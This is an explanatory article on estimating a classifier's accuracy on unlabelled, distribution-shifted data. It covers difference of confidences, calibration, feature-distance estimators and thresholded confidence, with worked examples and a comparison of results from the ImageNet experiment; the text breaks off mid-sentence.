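# Predicting a model's accuracy on new data without labels: difference of confidences, related estimators and their limits

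## What is being predicted, and why do it without labels?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or collapsed lung or no collapsed lung for a chest X-ray. Its developers train it on examples labelled with the right answer, then measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on labelled examples they held back from training. That figure is a fair forecast of accuracy on new inputs as long as they come from the same population as the old ones. In use they often don't, and accuracy then tends to fall. The developers can't count the errors because the new inputs arrive without labels. Unsupervised accuracy estimation, also called automatic model evaluation, is the attempt to predict accuracy without those labels.

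The estimator has the trained classifier to work with, which stays as it is. It has source data, meaning data like that used in training, with a labelled held-out part that gives the classifier's known accuracy. And it has target data, a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Out comes one number. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, write the true value of that number as

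$$\mathrm{acc}(f,U)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(x,y)\in U}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $U$ is the target batch with its true labels, and the bracket counts 1 for each correct prediction. The estimator sees every $x$ and no $y$. Its error is the distance between its guess and $\mathrm{acc}(f,U)$.

Since the source accuracy is known, predicting the target accuracy is equivalent to predicting the accuracy gap, which is source accuracy minus target accuracy. For example, a classifier with 92% accuracy on source data and a predicted gap of 11 points has a predicted target accuracy of 81%. Identifying which predictions are wrong is a harder task, which Chen and colleagues treat separately as error detection. Improving the classifier on the new data is also a separate task.

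A model's accuracy can be much lower on new data than on the source data. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) took a dozen image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on related collections such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Accuracy fell by 23 points on average, and by 33 when the images were artificially corrupted. Using the source accuracy as the prediction would have overestimated accuracy by those amounts.

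### Two gaps with one name

"Generalisation gap" has an older meaning that doesn't involve a new setting. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines it as $|R(f)-\hat R_n(f)|$, where $R$ is the model's expected error over the whole population and $\hat R_n$ is its error on the $n$ available examples. Researchers usually use test error in place of $R$, and the textbook warns that this can hide noise in the test set, reuse of the data, and distribution shift (any difference between the processes that produced the source and target data).

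The older gap, between training and test accuracy, is also hard to explain. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) shows three networks that all classify close to 100% of their training images correctly but reach 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1% on test images from the same collection. Because training accuracy doesn't distinguish these networks, the researchers measured how far the training points lie from each network's decision boundaries at several layers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the gap from those distances. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks and found surprising failures among them. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) reports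 that cutting the learning rate, a training setting, to a tenth changed a popular measure of weight size by a factor of about a million, while the network's test error barely changed.

Even a flawless measure of this type would not help here, because it depends only on the network's weights and the training data, not on the target data. It would predict the same accuracy for a network on sharp photographs as on pencil sketches. Guillory and colleagues make this point when they set such measures aside. An estimator for the accuracy gap has to use the target inputs, or what the classifier computes from them.

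### Labels that come late or never

Sometimes one can and should label some of the target data, but in many uses the labels become available only later. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only after an investigation, a customer's complaint or a chargeback (the customer's bank reversing the payment), and that a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". In regulated finance, where a replacement model also has to pass slow manual checks, the interval between suspecting a problem and confirming it can exceed six months.

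Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment won't find out whether it was legitimate. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, 15 of which reported missing or late labels as a challenge.

Late labels can delay or prevent the detection of a decline in a model's performance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated deployment of a mental-health classifier at 300 cases a day, with an alarm set to go off when precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) drops by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off shortly after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several simulation steps. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it had not gone off when the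 simulation ended.

In the hospital case, by contrast, labels are obtainable but expensive. Guillory and colleagues give the example of a practitioner who wants to use an X-ray classifier on data from a new hospital. Someone qualified would have to read a new set of images to find out how well the classifier works there. Performance can fall when a classifier is moved between hospitals. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. The networks' AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 7.3 to 12.5 points lower on MIMIC-CXR than on CheXpert. The CheXpert test had only 202 images, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The network that was better at detecting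 collapsed lungs on CheXpert was worse on MIMIC-CXR.

### What can change, and why an alarm on the inputs is not enough

Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability that input $x$ occurs with label $y$. It factors as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift** changes $p(x)$ and leaves $p(y\mid x)$ alone. A lender advertises to students and gets younger applicants. An applicant of a given age, income and debt is as likely to repay as before; the lender just sees a different mix of them.
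- **Label shift** changes $p(y)$ and leaves $p(x\mid y)$ alone. In winter more of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu looks the way it did in summer.
- **A change in the meaning of labels**, which engineers call concept drift, changes $p(y\mid x)$ itself. A text message about a missed parcel used to be genuine. Once swindlers copy the wording, the same text is probably a fraud.

(The categories aren't perfectly clean. Under label shift $p(y\mid x)$ moves as well, since a cough in January is more likely to be flu, but it moves in a way that one can work out from the new mix of labels.)

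Unlabelled data only gives information about $p(x)$. It can therefore reveal covariate shift in principle and label shift in part, but it can't reveal a change in $p(y \mid x)$ alone. This is why no estimator can be right under every kind of shift, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022).

Engineers mostly rely on alarms on the inputs. They compare this week's values with a reference period, feature by feature, and investigate when some distance passes a threshold. These alarms can go off for changes that don't matter and can fail to signal a real drop in performance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for changed inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered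 in practice. This is expected with large samples, where significance tests detect differences far too small to affect decisions. In the mental-health simulation, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while the input monitors gave no reliable signal. The monitors checked 22 features at every step, so a few alerts went off by chance even before anything had changed.

Solozobov ran a more controlled test, adding known shifts to about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free signals detected the covariate shift in every monitoring window. It missed a change in how the labels related to the inputs, and tuning could not have helped because the inputs themselves had not changed. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, only two included monitoring for this kind of change.

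Even a correct alarm doesn't show what caused the change. Leest and colleagues describe a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. If recorded listening drops, subscribers may be losing interest, and more of them will cancel. Or a faulty database join may have filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The inputs look alike in both cases, but the model's accuracy may differ.

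A distance between two batches of inputs is not in units of accuracy, and it doesn't depend on the classifier, so it is the same for a robust model and a brittle one that receive the same data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that some shifts degrade a model and others don't, which is why knowing without labels when to retrain remains an open challenge.

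### Confidence and calibration

So it makes sense to look at the classifier's outputs. A neural network first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Ordinarily $T=1$. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

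Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes gives a photograph the raw scores 4, 2 and 0. The probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (after rounding), so it predicts "cat" with confidence 0.87. If it gives 100 held-out source photographs a top confidence of 0.87 each, a calibrated classifier would get about 87 right. If this one gets only 67 right, its overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, is 20 points. The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number $T$, chosen to make the true labels of held-out source examples as probable as possible. With $T=2$ the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.67, which matches the accuracy. "Cat" still has the highest score, so the predictions and the accuracy don't change.

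Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made this method standard in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$, predictions made with confidence $p$ are right with probability $p$. Neural networks of the early 2000s were nearly calibrated on two-class problems, but the much more accurate networks of 2017 were not. To measure miscalibration, Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For a 110-layer network on a 100-class image task, the average difference was 16.5 percentage points, and temperature scaling cut it to 1.3.

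If a classifier is calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there equals its accuracy, so the accuracy can be computed without labels. But a classifier calibrated on the source data may not be calibrated on the target data. Suppose the animal classifier is moved to a blurrier camera and its raw scores shrink to 3, 1.5 and 0. With $T=2$ its confidence is now 0.59, but that doesn't guarantee that 59 out of 100 such predictions are right. If only 50 are, the classifier is overconfident again, by 9 points, and this could not have been detected from the source data.

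Experiments bear this out, although Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that recent image networks tend to be underconfident on source data. They also found that shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, so without temperature scaling such a network can become better calibrated as the images get worse. Scaling removes the initial underconfidence, which would otherwise offset some of that rise. For one recent network under severe corruption, the scaled version was worse calibrated than the raw one. The chest X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. The networks were underconfident on source data, so the fitted temperatures were all below 1, and scaling brought no consistent improvement in calibration at the new hospital. Zhang and colleagues stress that scaling raised confidence on wrong predictions in all four comparisons, but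 this is close to automatic, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence on every prediction.

Choosing a better calibration method helps only to a limited extent. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts and found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on source data.

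### Earlier attempts

The idea of measuring error without labels is older than deep learning. It began with several judges of the same items, either human annotators or classifiers. Suppose three classifiers answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies $a_1,a_2,a_3$. Each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, and they make their errors independently. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $c_{12}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$, which rearranges to $2c_{12}-1=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$. The three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 82% of items and all three classifiers do better than chance, each must be 90% accurate. But classifiers trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree more often than the independence assumption predicts and the method overestimates their accuracy.

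Chen and colleagues' survey of this earlier work lists variants that use agreement rates, logical constraints between classes or spectral methods, and others that assume a known mix of labels or a conditional independence structure in the data. Later researchers stopped relying on multiple classifiers and tried to learn how a model's accuracy depends on the dataset. In 2021 Deng and Zheng built a large set of sample datasets, computed summary statistics for each, and fitted a regression to predict accuracy from those statistics. This method requires labelled data from many different distributions, and the fitted relation may not hold for a shift unlike any of them. The same year, Guillory and colleagues compared several statistics of this kind, which measure the distance between datasets, with a much simpler quantity computed only from the classifier's confidences.

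## How does the difference of confidences estimate a fall in accuracy?

That simpler quantity starts from average confidence (AC), the mean of a classifier's confidences over a dataset. For a target batch $T$ it is

$$\mathrm{AC}_T=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\max_k p_k(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ for input $x$. AC can serve as an accuracy estimate on its own, without any labels, not even source labels, but it is too high wherever the classifier is overconfident. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) raises this problem for radar, where a detector's AC can overstate how well it works once deployed.

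Guillory and colleagues noticed that a classifier may be overconfident on the source data too. Their example is ResNet-101, a 101-layer image network, whose AC exceeded its accuracy both on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on sketches of the same kinds of object. If confidence is too high by a similar amount in both places, the change in confidence may still be about right. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high gives the wrong weight, but it gives the right weight loss as long as the fault stays at two kilos. The difference of confidences (DoC) is this change:

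$$\mathrm{DoC}=\mathrm{AC}_S-\mathrm{AC}_T,$$

where $S$ is the held-out source data. DoC is positive when the classifier is less confident on the target data than on the source data.

### From DoC to an accuracy estimate

The shortest route is to treat DoC as the accuracy gap itself. One runs the classifier on the held-out source data, notes its accuracy $a_S$ and its average confidence, runs it on the target data, notes the average confidence there, and subtracts:

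$$\hat a_T=a_S-\mathrm{DoC}.$$

Guillory and colleagues call this version DoC-Feat. It is a direct estimate that requires no fitting and uses labels only from the source data.

The other version, which they call simply DoC, uses the difference as an input to a regression. It needs a collection of example shifts with labels. For each example dataset $C$ one computes DoC and the true accuracy gap $a_S-a_C$, and then chooses the function $R$ that minimises

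$$\sum_{C}\bigl(R(\mathrm{DoC}_{S,C})-(a_S-a_C)\bigr)^2.$$

In the main experiments, $R$ is a straight line fitted separately for each classifier. The estimated accuracy on a new unlabelled dataset is $a_S-R(\mathrm{DoC})$. One can create the example shifts without new annotation by blurring or darkening the labelled source images and keeping their labels. But the line then describes how the classifier behaves on blurred and darkened images, and it may behave differently on the target data.

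A third variant replaces confidence with entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which measures how spread out all the probabilities are. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for one image, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. The confidence is 0.6 for both images, but the entropy is 0.67 for the first and 0.95 for the second. The difference of average entropy (DoE) is the average entropy on source data minus that on target data. Entropy rises when a classifier becomes less sure, so DoE usually has the opposite sign to DoC, and the regression fits a negative slope. DoE has no direct version, because entropy is not on the same scale as accuracy.

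All of these need an adjustment when the target dataset contains only some of the classes. Two of the ImageNet relatives in the experiment, for example, cover 200 of the 1,000 classes. Guillory and colleagues compute the source accuracy and source confidence only on images from the shared classes, and take the largest probability among those classes as the confidence. The user therefore has to know which classes can occur in the target data.

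In later papers, "DoC" usually means the direct estimate, as it does in Garg and colleagues' work and in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025).

### The exact error of the direct estimate

Let $o_S=\mathrm{AC}_S-a_S$ be the classifier's overconfidence on source data and $o_T=\mathrm{AC}_T-a_T$ its overconfidence on target data, where $a_T$ is the true target accuracy. Then

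$$\hat a_T-a_T=a_S-(\mathrm{AC}_S-\mathrm{AC}_T)-a_T=(\mathrm{AC}_T-a_T)-(\mathrm{AC}_S-a_S)=o_T-o_S.$$

The direct estimate exceeds the true accuracy by exactly the rise in overconfidence from source to target. This follows from algebra, so it holds for every classifier and every kind of shift.

For example, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.76 and an average confidence of 0.80 on the source data, so its overconfidence is 0.04. Its average confidence on the target data is 0.62. DoC is therefore 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18, and the direct estimate of target accuracy is 0.76 − 0.18 = 0.58. Labels obtained later show that the true accuracy was 0.50. Overconfidence had risen by 0.08, to 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12, so the estimate was 0.08 too high. AC alone would have been 0.12 too high.

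(The same numbers help with a trap in the literature. Guillory and colleagues define the accuracy gap as source minus target but then write that one adds it to the source accuracy, when one has to subtract it. Garg and colleagues describe their formula as an estimate of error, and write it as source error plus target confidence minus source confidence. Here that gives 0.24 + 0.62 − 0.80 = 0.06, an accuracy of 94% on data that the classifier is much less sure about. The correct form in terms of error is source error plus DoC, 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42. This is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, since the errors they report are far too small for the printed formula.)

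Rearranging the identity gives $\hat a_T=\mathrm{AC}_T-o_S$, so the direct estimate is AC minus the classifier's overconfidence on the source data. If the classifier is overconfident on both source and target data, the direct estimate is more accurate than AC as long as $o_S$ is less than twice $o_T$. If it is underconfident on source data, as Hekler and colleagues found recent image networks tend to be, subtracting $o_S$ can make the estimate worse. For example, with $o_S=-0.05$ and $o_T=0.03$, AC is 3 percentage points too high and the direct estimate is 8 points too high.

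AC and the direct estimate always differ by exactly the source overconfidence $o_S$, so they should nearly agree if temperature scaling has already brought $o_S$ close to zero. Garg and colleagues' measurements mostly fit this. For one network on natural shifts of ImageNet, the mean absolute error (MAE) was 18.1 points for AC and 8.1 for the direct estimate before scaling, and 6.0 and 5.8 after it. The one clear exception was a set of satellite images, where the errors after scaling were 12.8 and 4.5. That 8.3-point difference means that scaling left average confidence at least that far from accuracy on the source data. This can happen because ordinary temperature scaling chooses the temperature that makes the true labels most probable, not the one that matches average confidence to accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues,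 2026) does choose the temperature to match them, treats DoC as another way of making the same match, and also fits a separate correction for each class.

Temperature scaling also improved the direct estimate, reducing its MAE on ImageNet corruptions from 13.6 to 7.9 points. This is probably because confidences close to 1 change little when the raw scores change. For example, if there are two classes and the gap between their raw scores shrinks from 6 to 4 on the target data, confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.982, less than 2 points. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 leaves the predictions unchanged but reduces the gaps to 3 and 2, so the fall in confidence that DoC measures is about 7 points, from 0.95 to 0.88.

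The error of the direct estimate depends on how much overconfidence changes between the two datasets, so some advice that improves calibration may not improve the estimate. Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the calibration data improves calibration under shift. That helps someone who relies on AC, but it may not change the direct estimate. If recalibration lowers average confidence by 5 points on both datasets, for example, DoC stays the same.

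Good calibration on both the source and target data guarantees that the direct estimate has a small error. The binned measure of miscalibration that Guo and colleagues used is always at least as large as the absolute overconfidence on the same data, so the estimate's error can't exceed the sum of that measure on source and target. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad collections of data) were considerably better calibrated on both datasets than classifiers trained from scratch. The direct estimate should therefore tend to be more accurate for the fine-tuned classifiers, though the study measured only calibration, not the error of accuracy estimates.

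The benchmark by Deng, Tu and colleagues shows the identity at work from another side. They fixed a classifier, computed each measure on many shifted datasets, and recorded how well a straight line relates the measure to accuracy ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit). The average $R^2$ was 0.865 for DoC and 0.863 for AC. This near-tie is no surprise. For one classifier the two differ by a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change how well a line fits. (The small differences probably come from the nonlinear scale on which they compared the measures with accuracy.)

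The constant does matter when the classifiers differ. In a second test, Deng, Tu and colleagues ranked many classifiers by their estimated accuracy on a single dataset. On datasets related to ImageNet, the rank correlation with true accuracy averaged 0.94 for DoC and 0.81 for AC. But the direct estimate includes source accuracy, which often ranks classifiers well by itself when the shift is mild, so some of DoC's advantage may come from source accuracy rather than confidence. On three harder tasks, including tumour detection in tissue slides and animal recognition in camera-trap photographs, the correlation averaged 0.55 for DoC and 0.57 for AC.

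### What a fitted slope can absorb

Overconfidence usually rises under shift, which makes the direct estimate too optimistic. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who still use DoC as a standard baseline, assume in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that a trained classifier typically becomes somewhat overconfident on shifted data. A regression can correct the estimate if the rise in overconfidence follows a pattern.

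The identity gives the true accuracy gap as

$$a_S-a_T=\mathrm{DoC}+(o_T-o_S).$$

If overconfidence rises in proportion to the fall in confidence, so that $o_T-o_S=k\cdot\mathrm{DoC}$ for some constant $k$, then the accuracy gap is $(1+k)\,\mathrm{DoC}$, and a line with slope $1+k$ predicts it perfectly. In the worked example, overconfidence rose by 0.08 while confidence fell by 0.18, so $k$ is 0.44 and the slope is 1.44. The fitted estimate of accuracy is 0.76 − 1.44 × 0.18 = 0.50, which is correct.

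This assumes that $k$ is the same for the new shift as for the example shifts. If it isn't, the slope adds an error. Suppose another batch also has an average confidence of 0.62, but the classifier is no more overconfident on it than on the source data, so the true accuracy is 0.58. The direct estimate is also 0.58, but the fitted estimate is again 0.50, which is 8 points too low. The two batches have the same DoC, so any function of DoC must give them the same prediction, however many example shifts are used to fit it.

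Garg and colleagues tested how well a fitted line works on kinds of shift it was not fitted to. They used image collections whose broad classes each contain several subgroups, trained networks on some subgroups, and tested them on others. On a collection of 17 broad classes of living things, the direct estimate missed the accuracy on the new subgroups by 24.4 points on average. A line fitted to labelled shifts that involved only the subgroups seen in training reduced this error to 13.3 points, which is still too large for most decisions about whether to use a classifier.

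A slope is also of little use when confidence barely changes between datasets. Li, Zhao and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes. When they turned its raw similarity scores into probabilities without rescaling, every class got nearly the same probability, even for images that CLIP classified correctly. On any dataset, the average confidence of such a classifier is close to one divided by the number of classes, so DoC is close to zero and the direct estimate repeats the source accuracy. The scores must be rescaled before DoC can be informative.

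### The ImageNet experiment

Guillory and colleagues tested the estimators on their 12 ImageNet classifiers. Nine had standard designs, from AlexNet (2012) to much deeper residual networks, and three were trained with methods intended to make them robust to altered images. All were convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small local filters, so the results are best read as evidence of how the method performed on networks of that period.

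They sorted the shifts into three groups. The first held 11 artificial corruptions, such as noise, fog, snow and image compression, each at five strengths. The second held eight more, mostly blurs. The third held six natural datasets, whose shifts came from how people had collected the images: three versions of a re-collected ImageNet test set, and one set each of video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. In the main test, they fitted each regression on the first group and then predicted accuracy on the natural datasets, so the fitting data contained no examples of the kind of shift used to judge the methods.

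Accuracy fell by 23 points on average, which was the error to beat. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 9.2 points for AC (a table in the supplement gives 8.7), 7.2 for the direct estimate, 7.5 for the entropy variant and 5.0 for the fitted DoC. By the identity, 9.2 points is also the average size of the overconfidence on the natural datasets, and 7.2 is the average size of its change from source to target. Nearly all the errors were overestimates of accuracy.

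Most of the improvement over assuming no change therefore came from using confidence at all. Subtracting the overconfidence on the source data improved the estimate by another 2 points, and fitting the slope improved it by 2.2 more. Replacing the line with a small neural network, which is more flexible, produced the same pattern.

Errors varied widely around these averages from one dataset to another. AC was within 5 points on the video frames and the easiest version of the re-collected test set, but did much worse on sketches and renditions, many of which aren't photographs. The fitted DoC roughly halved the error on every natural dataset, but its errors on sketches and renditions were still larger than AC's errors on the other four. Guillory and colleagues also compared a single ResNet-101 with an ensemble of five residual networks, because averaging several networks was then the best known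 way to keep confidence reliable under shift. They could predict the single network's accuracy more closely with DoC than the ensemble's accuracy from its confidence. Errors were far larger on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, and DoC did not beat AC for one of the robustly trained networks or for two kinds of blur.

The error of the fitted DoC depended considerably on the choice of example shifts. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines on the second group of corruptions instead of the first, its MAE on natural datasets rose from 5.0 to 6.6 points, little better than the 7.2 of the direct estimate, which needs no examples. When they fitted the lines on the natural datasets and predicted accuracy on the two groups of corruptions, the errors were 7.0 and 9.6 points, compared with 5.8 and 4.3 for the direct estimate. On the second group, the fitted DoC was also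 worse than plain AC (7.5). This is probably because overconfidence rises more, for a given fall in confidence, on sketches and renditions than on corrupted photographs. A slope fitted on natural shifts is then too steep for corruptions, and one fitted on corruptions is too shallow for natural shifts, though still better than a slope of 1. Labelled example shifts are therefore worth having if they resemble the expected target data, but otherwise fitting to them can increase the error.

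DoC tracks accuracy less consistently across newer networks. In the benchmark by Deng, Tu and colleagues, it had an $R^2$ of 0.97 on corrupted ImageNet images for a vision transformer but only 0.54 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. These values come from lines fitted to the true accuracies on the test shifts themselves, so for ConvNeXt even the best linear fit leaves almost half of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Measures that also include how evenly the predictions spread over the classes fitted better.

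### Why distances between datasets did worse

The rival methods in the ImageNet experiment also go from a single number to an accuracy gap through a regression. The number comes from the classifier's features, the values in its last layer before the raw scores. Let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ be the average feature vectors on source and target data. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), in the simple form that Guillory and colleagues used, is the length of $\mu_S-\mu_T$. The Fréchet distance also compares how the features vary around their averages:

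$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_S-\mu_T\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_T-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

where $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ are the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the two covariance matrices are equal, the second term is zero and only the distance between the averages remains.

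In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020; conference version 2021), Deng and Zheng introduced the term automatic model evaluation and built the first system for it, based on the Fréchet distance. They made their sample datasets from a single original dataset. For a classifier of everyday objects, they cut the objects out of labelled images, pasted them onto random backgrounds, and applied three random changes, such as rotation or a shift in colour. They repeated this with different backgrounds and changes to make 1,600 datasets with known labels, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each. Accuracy tended to fall as the Fréchet distance from the training data increased, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. They then fitted a line to predict accuracy from the distance, and separately trained a small neural network that also received the averages and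 a compressed form of the covariances.

The line underestimated accuracy on Caltech, a real dataset of photographs in which the object stands out against a simple background. Such pictures are easy to classify, and the classifier got 93.4% of them right. But they look very different from the cluttered scenes in the training data, so the Fréchet distance was large and the line predicted 79.8%. The neural network predicted 89.4%, presumably because the extra statistics helped it distinguish a simple background from a harmful change. Its root mean square error was 3.0 points over the three real datasets of everyday objects and 1.5 points over two datasets of digits. These results are good, but they cover only five real datasets.

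Another way to measure distance is to train a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell source inputs from target inputs by their features. The better it separates them, the larger the estimated shift. Guillory and colleagues scored this classifier by its AUC and by the A-proxy, $2(1-2\times\text{error})$, which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation.

Rotation prediction uses a second task instead of a distance. The classifier must tell whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and nobody has to label the images by hand because the turn applied is the label. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, trained networks on object recognition and rotation prediction together, with shared features and a separate output layer for each task. Across hundreds of altered datasets, accuracy on one task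 was strongly correlated with accuracy on the other (0.88 or more). They attribute this to the shared features, since a shift that makes those features less suitable hurts both tasks. A line fitted to the altered datasets predicted accuracy on three real photograph collections with a typical error of 2.7 points. The method did worse on one set of handwritten digits, where it predicted 53% accuracy and the true figure was 66%.

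The table gives the MAE of each method in Guillory and colleagues' experiment, in percentage points, with all regressions fitted on the first group of corruptions.

| Method | Needs labelled shifted data | Held-out corruptions | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | no | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| AC | no | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Direct estimate (DoC-Feat) | no | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| Fitted DoC | yes | 3.9 | 5.0 |
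| Fitted entropy difference (DoE) | yes | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Fréchet distance | yes | 3.9 | 11.3 |
| MMD | yes | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Domain classifier, AUC | yes | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Domain classifier, A-proxy | yes | 5.2 | 33.5 |
| Rotation prediction | yes | 9.4 | 11.5 |

Nearly every method worked on held-out corruptions, and the Fréchet distance did as well as DoC. On natural shifts, however, the alternatives to DoC all did worse than plain AC, which requires no fitting. Testing on corruptions alone would not have revealed this difference.

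Corruptions are an easy case for a distance between features because the corrupted images all start from the same photographs. Stronger noise moves the features further and causes more errors, so the distance grows as accuracy falls, and the relationship is similar for snow or compression. A natural dataset differs from ImageNet in many respects, some of which have no effect on accuracy. For example, the last layer of a common residual network computes 1,000 raw scores from 2,048 features, so the features can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. Movement in those directions adds to the Fréchet distance and to MMD, but it doesn't affect DoC because the predictions and confidences stay the same.

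Domain classifiers suffer most from this because they can use any consistent difference to tell two datasets apart, even one that doesn't lower accuracy. Guillory and colleagues found that the two domain-classifier scores correlated with the true accuracy gaps on natural shifts better than any other measures except the confidence measures, yet gave the worst predictions. They attribute this to fitting each regression only on corruptions, which made it overfit to them, while the relation on natural shifts is different. The A-proxy's error of 33.5 points is larger than the average gap itself, which is possible only if, on some datasets, it predicted a rise in accuracy or a fall more than twice as large as the real one.

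Guillory and colleagues tested two of the rival methods in weaker forms than their inventors had proposed. For rotation prediction, they kept the classifier's features fixed and trained only a new output layer, whereas Deng, Gould and Zheng had trained both tasks together. Fixed features suit someone who has a finished classifier and can't retrain it, but they weaken the link between the two tasks, which the method depends on. The regressions on the Fréchet distance used only that distance, without the averages and covariances that Deng and Zheng had needed for a good prediction on Caltech. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using a single distance, but weaker evidence against learning from a fuller description of the data. Rotation prediction would have some limits even with joint training. A ball looks the same at every angle, so rotation accuracy on photographs of balls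 would be poor however well the classifier recognised them.

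## Do other summaries of the model's outputs predict accuracy better?

DoC reduces a classifier's outputs on a dataset to their mean confidence, which discards how the confidences are distributed and which classes the classifier predicted. For example, the mean is 0.75 whether every confidence is 0.75 or half are 1.0 and half are 0.5. Several later estimators summarise the same outputs differently.

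### Counting instead of averaging

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the mean with a count. Each example gets a score $s(x)$, which should be high when the classifier is likely to be right. The score can be the confidence or the negative entropy. One chooses a threshold $t$ on the held-out source data so that the share of examples below it equals the source error, and then counts the target examples that reach it:

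$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbb{1}[s(x)<t]=1-a_S,\qquad \hat a_T=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbb{1}[s(x)\ge t].$$

Suppose a classifier has confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.55 on ten source examples and gets two of them wrong. The threshold must have two source examples below it, so it can be any value between 0.66 and 0.74, such as 0.70. On ten target examples, the confidences are 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.79, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.44. Four of these are below 0.70, so the estimated target accuracy is 60%. On the same numbers, AC gives 74% and the direct DoC estimate gives 71%.

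ATC can work with a badly calibrated model because it uses only the order of the scores. Squaring every confidence in the example would change the threshold to 0.49, but the same four target examples would fall below it, so ATC's estimate would stay the same. AC would drop from 74% to 58%.

The two source examples below the threshold need not be the two that the classifier got wrong. Suppose the errors were at 0.90 and 0.55. Then there is one wrong prediction above the threshold (0.90) and one right prediction below it (0.66), and the two mistakes cancel. This gives an exact expression for the error of ATC, much like the one for DoC. The estimate counts everything above the threshold, and the true accuracy counts everything that is right, so

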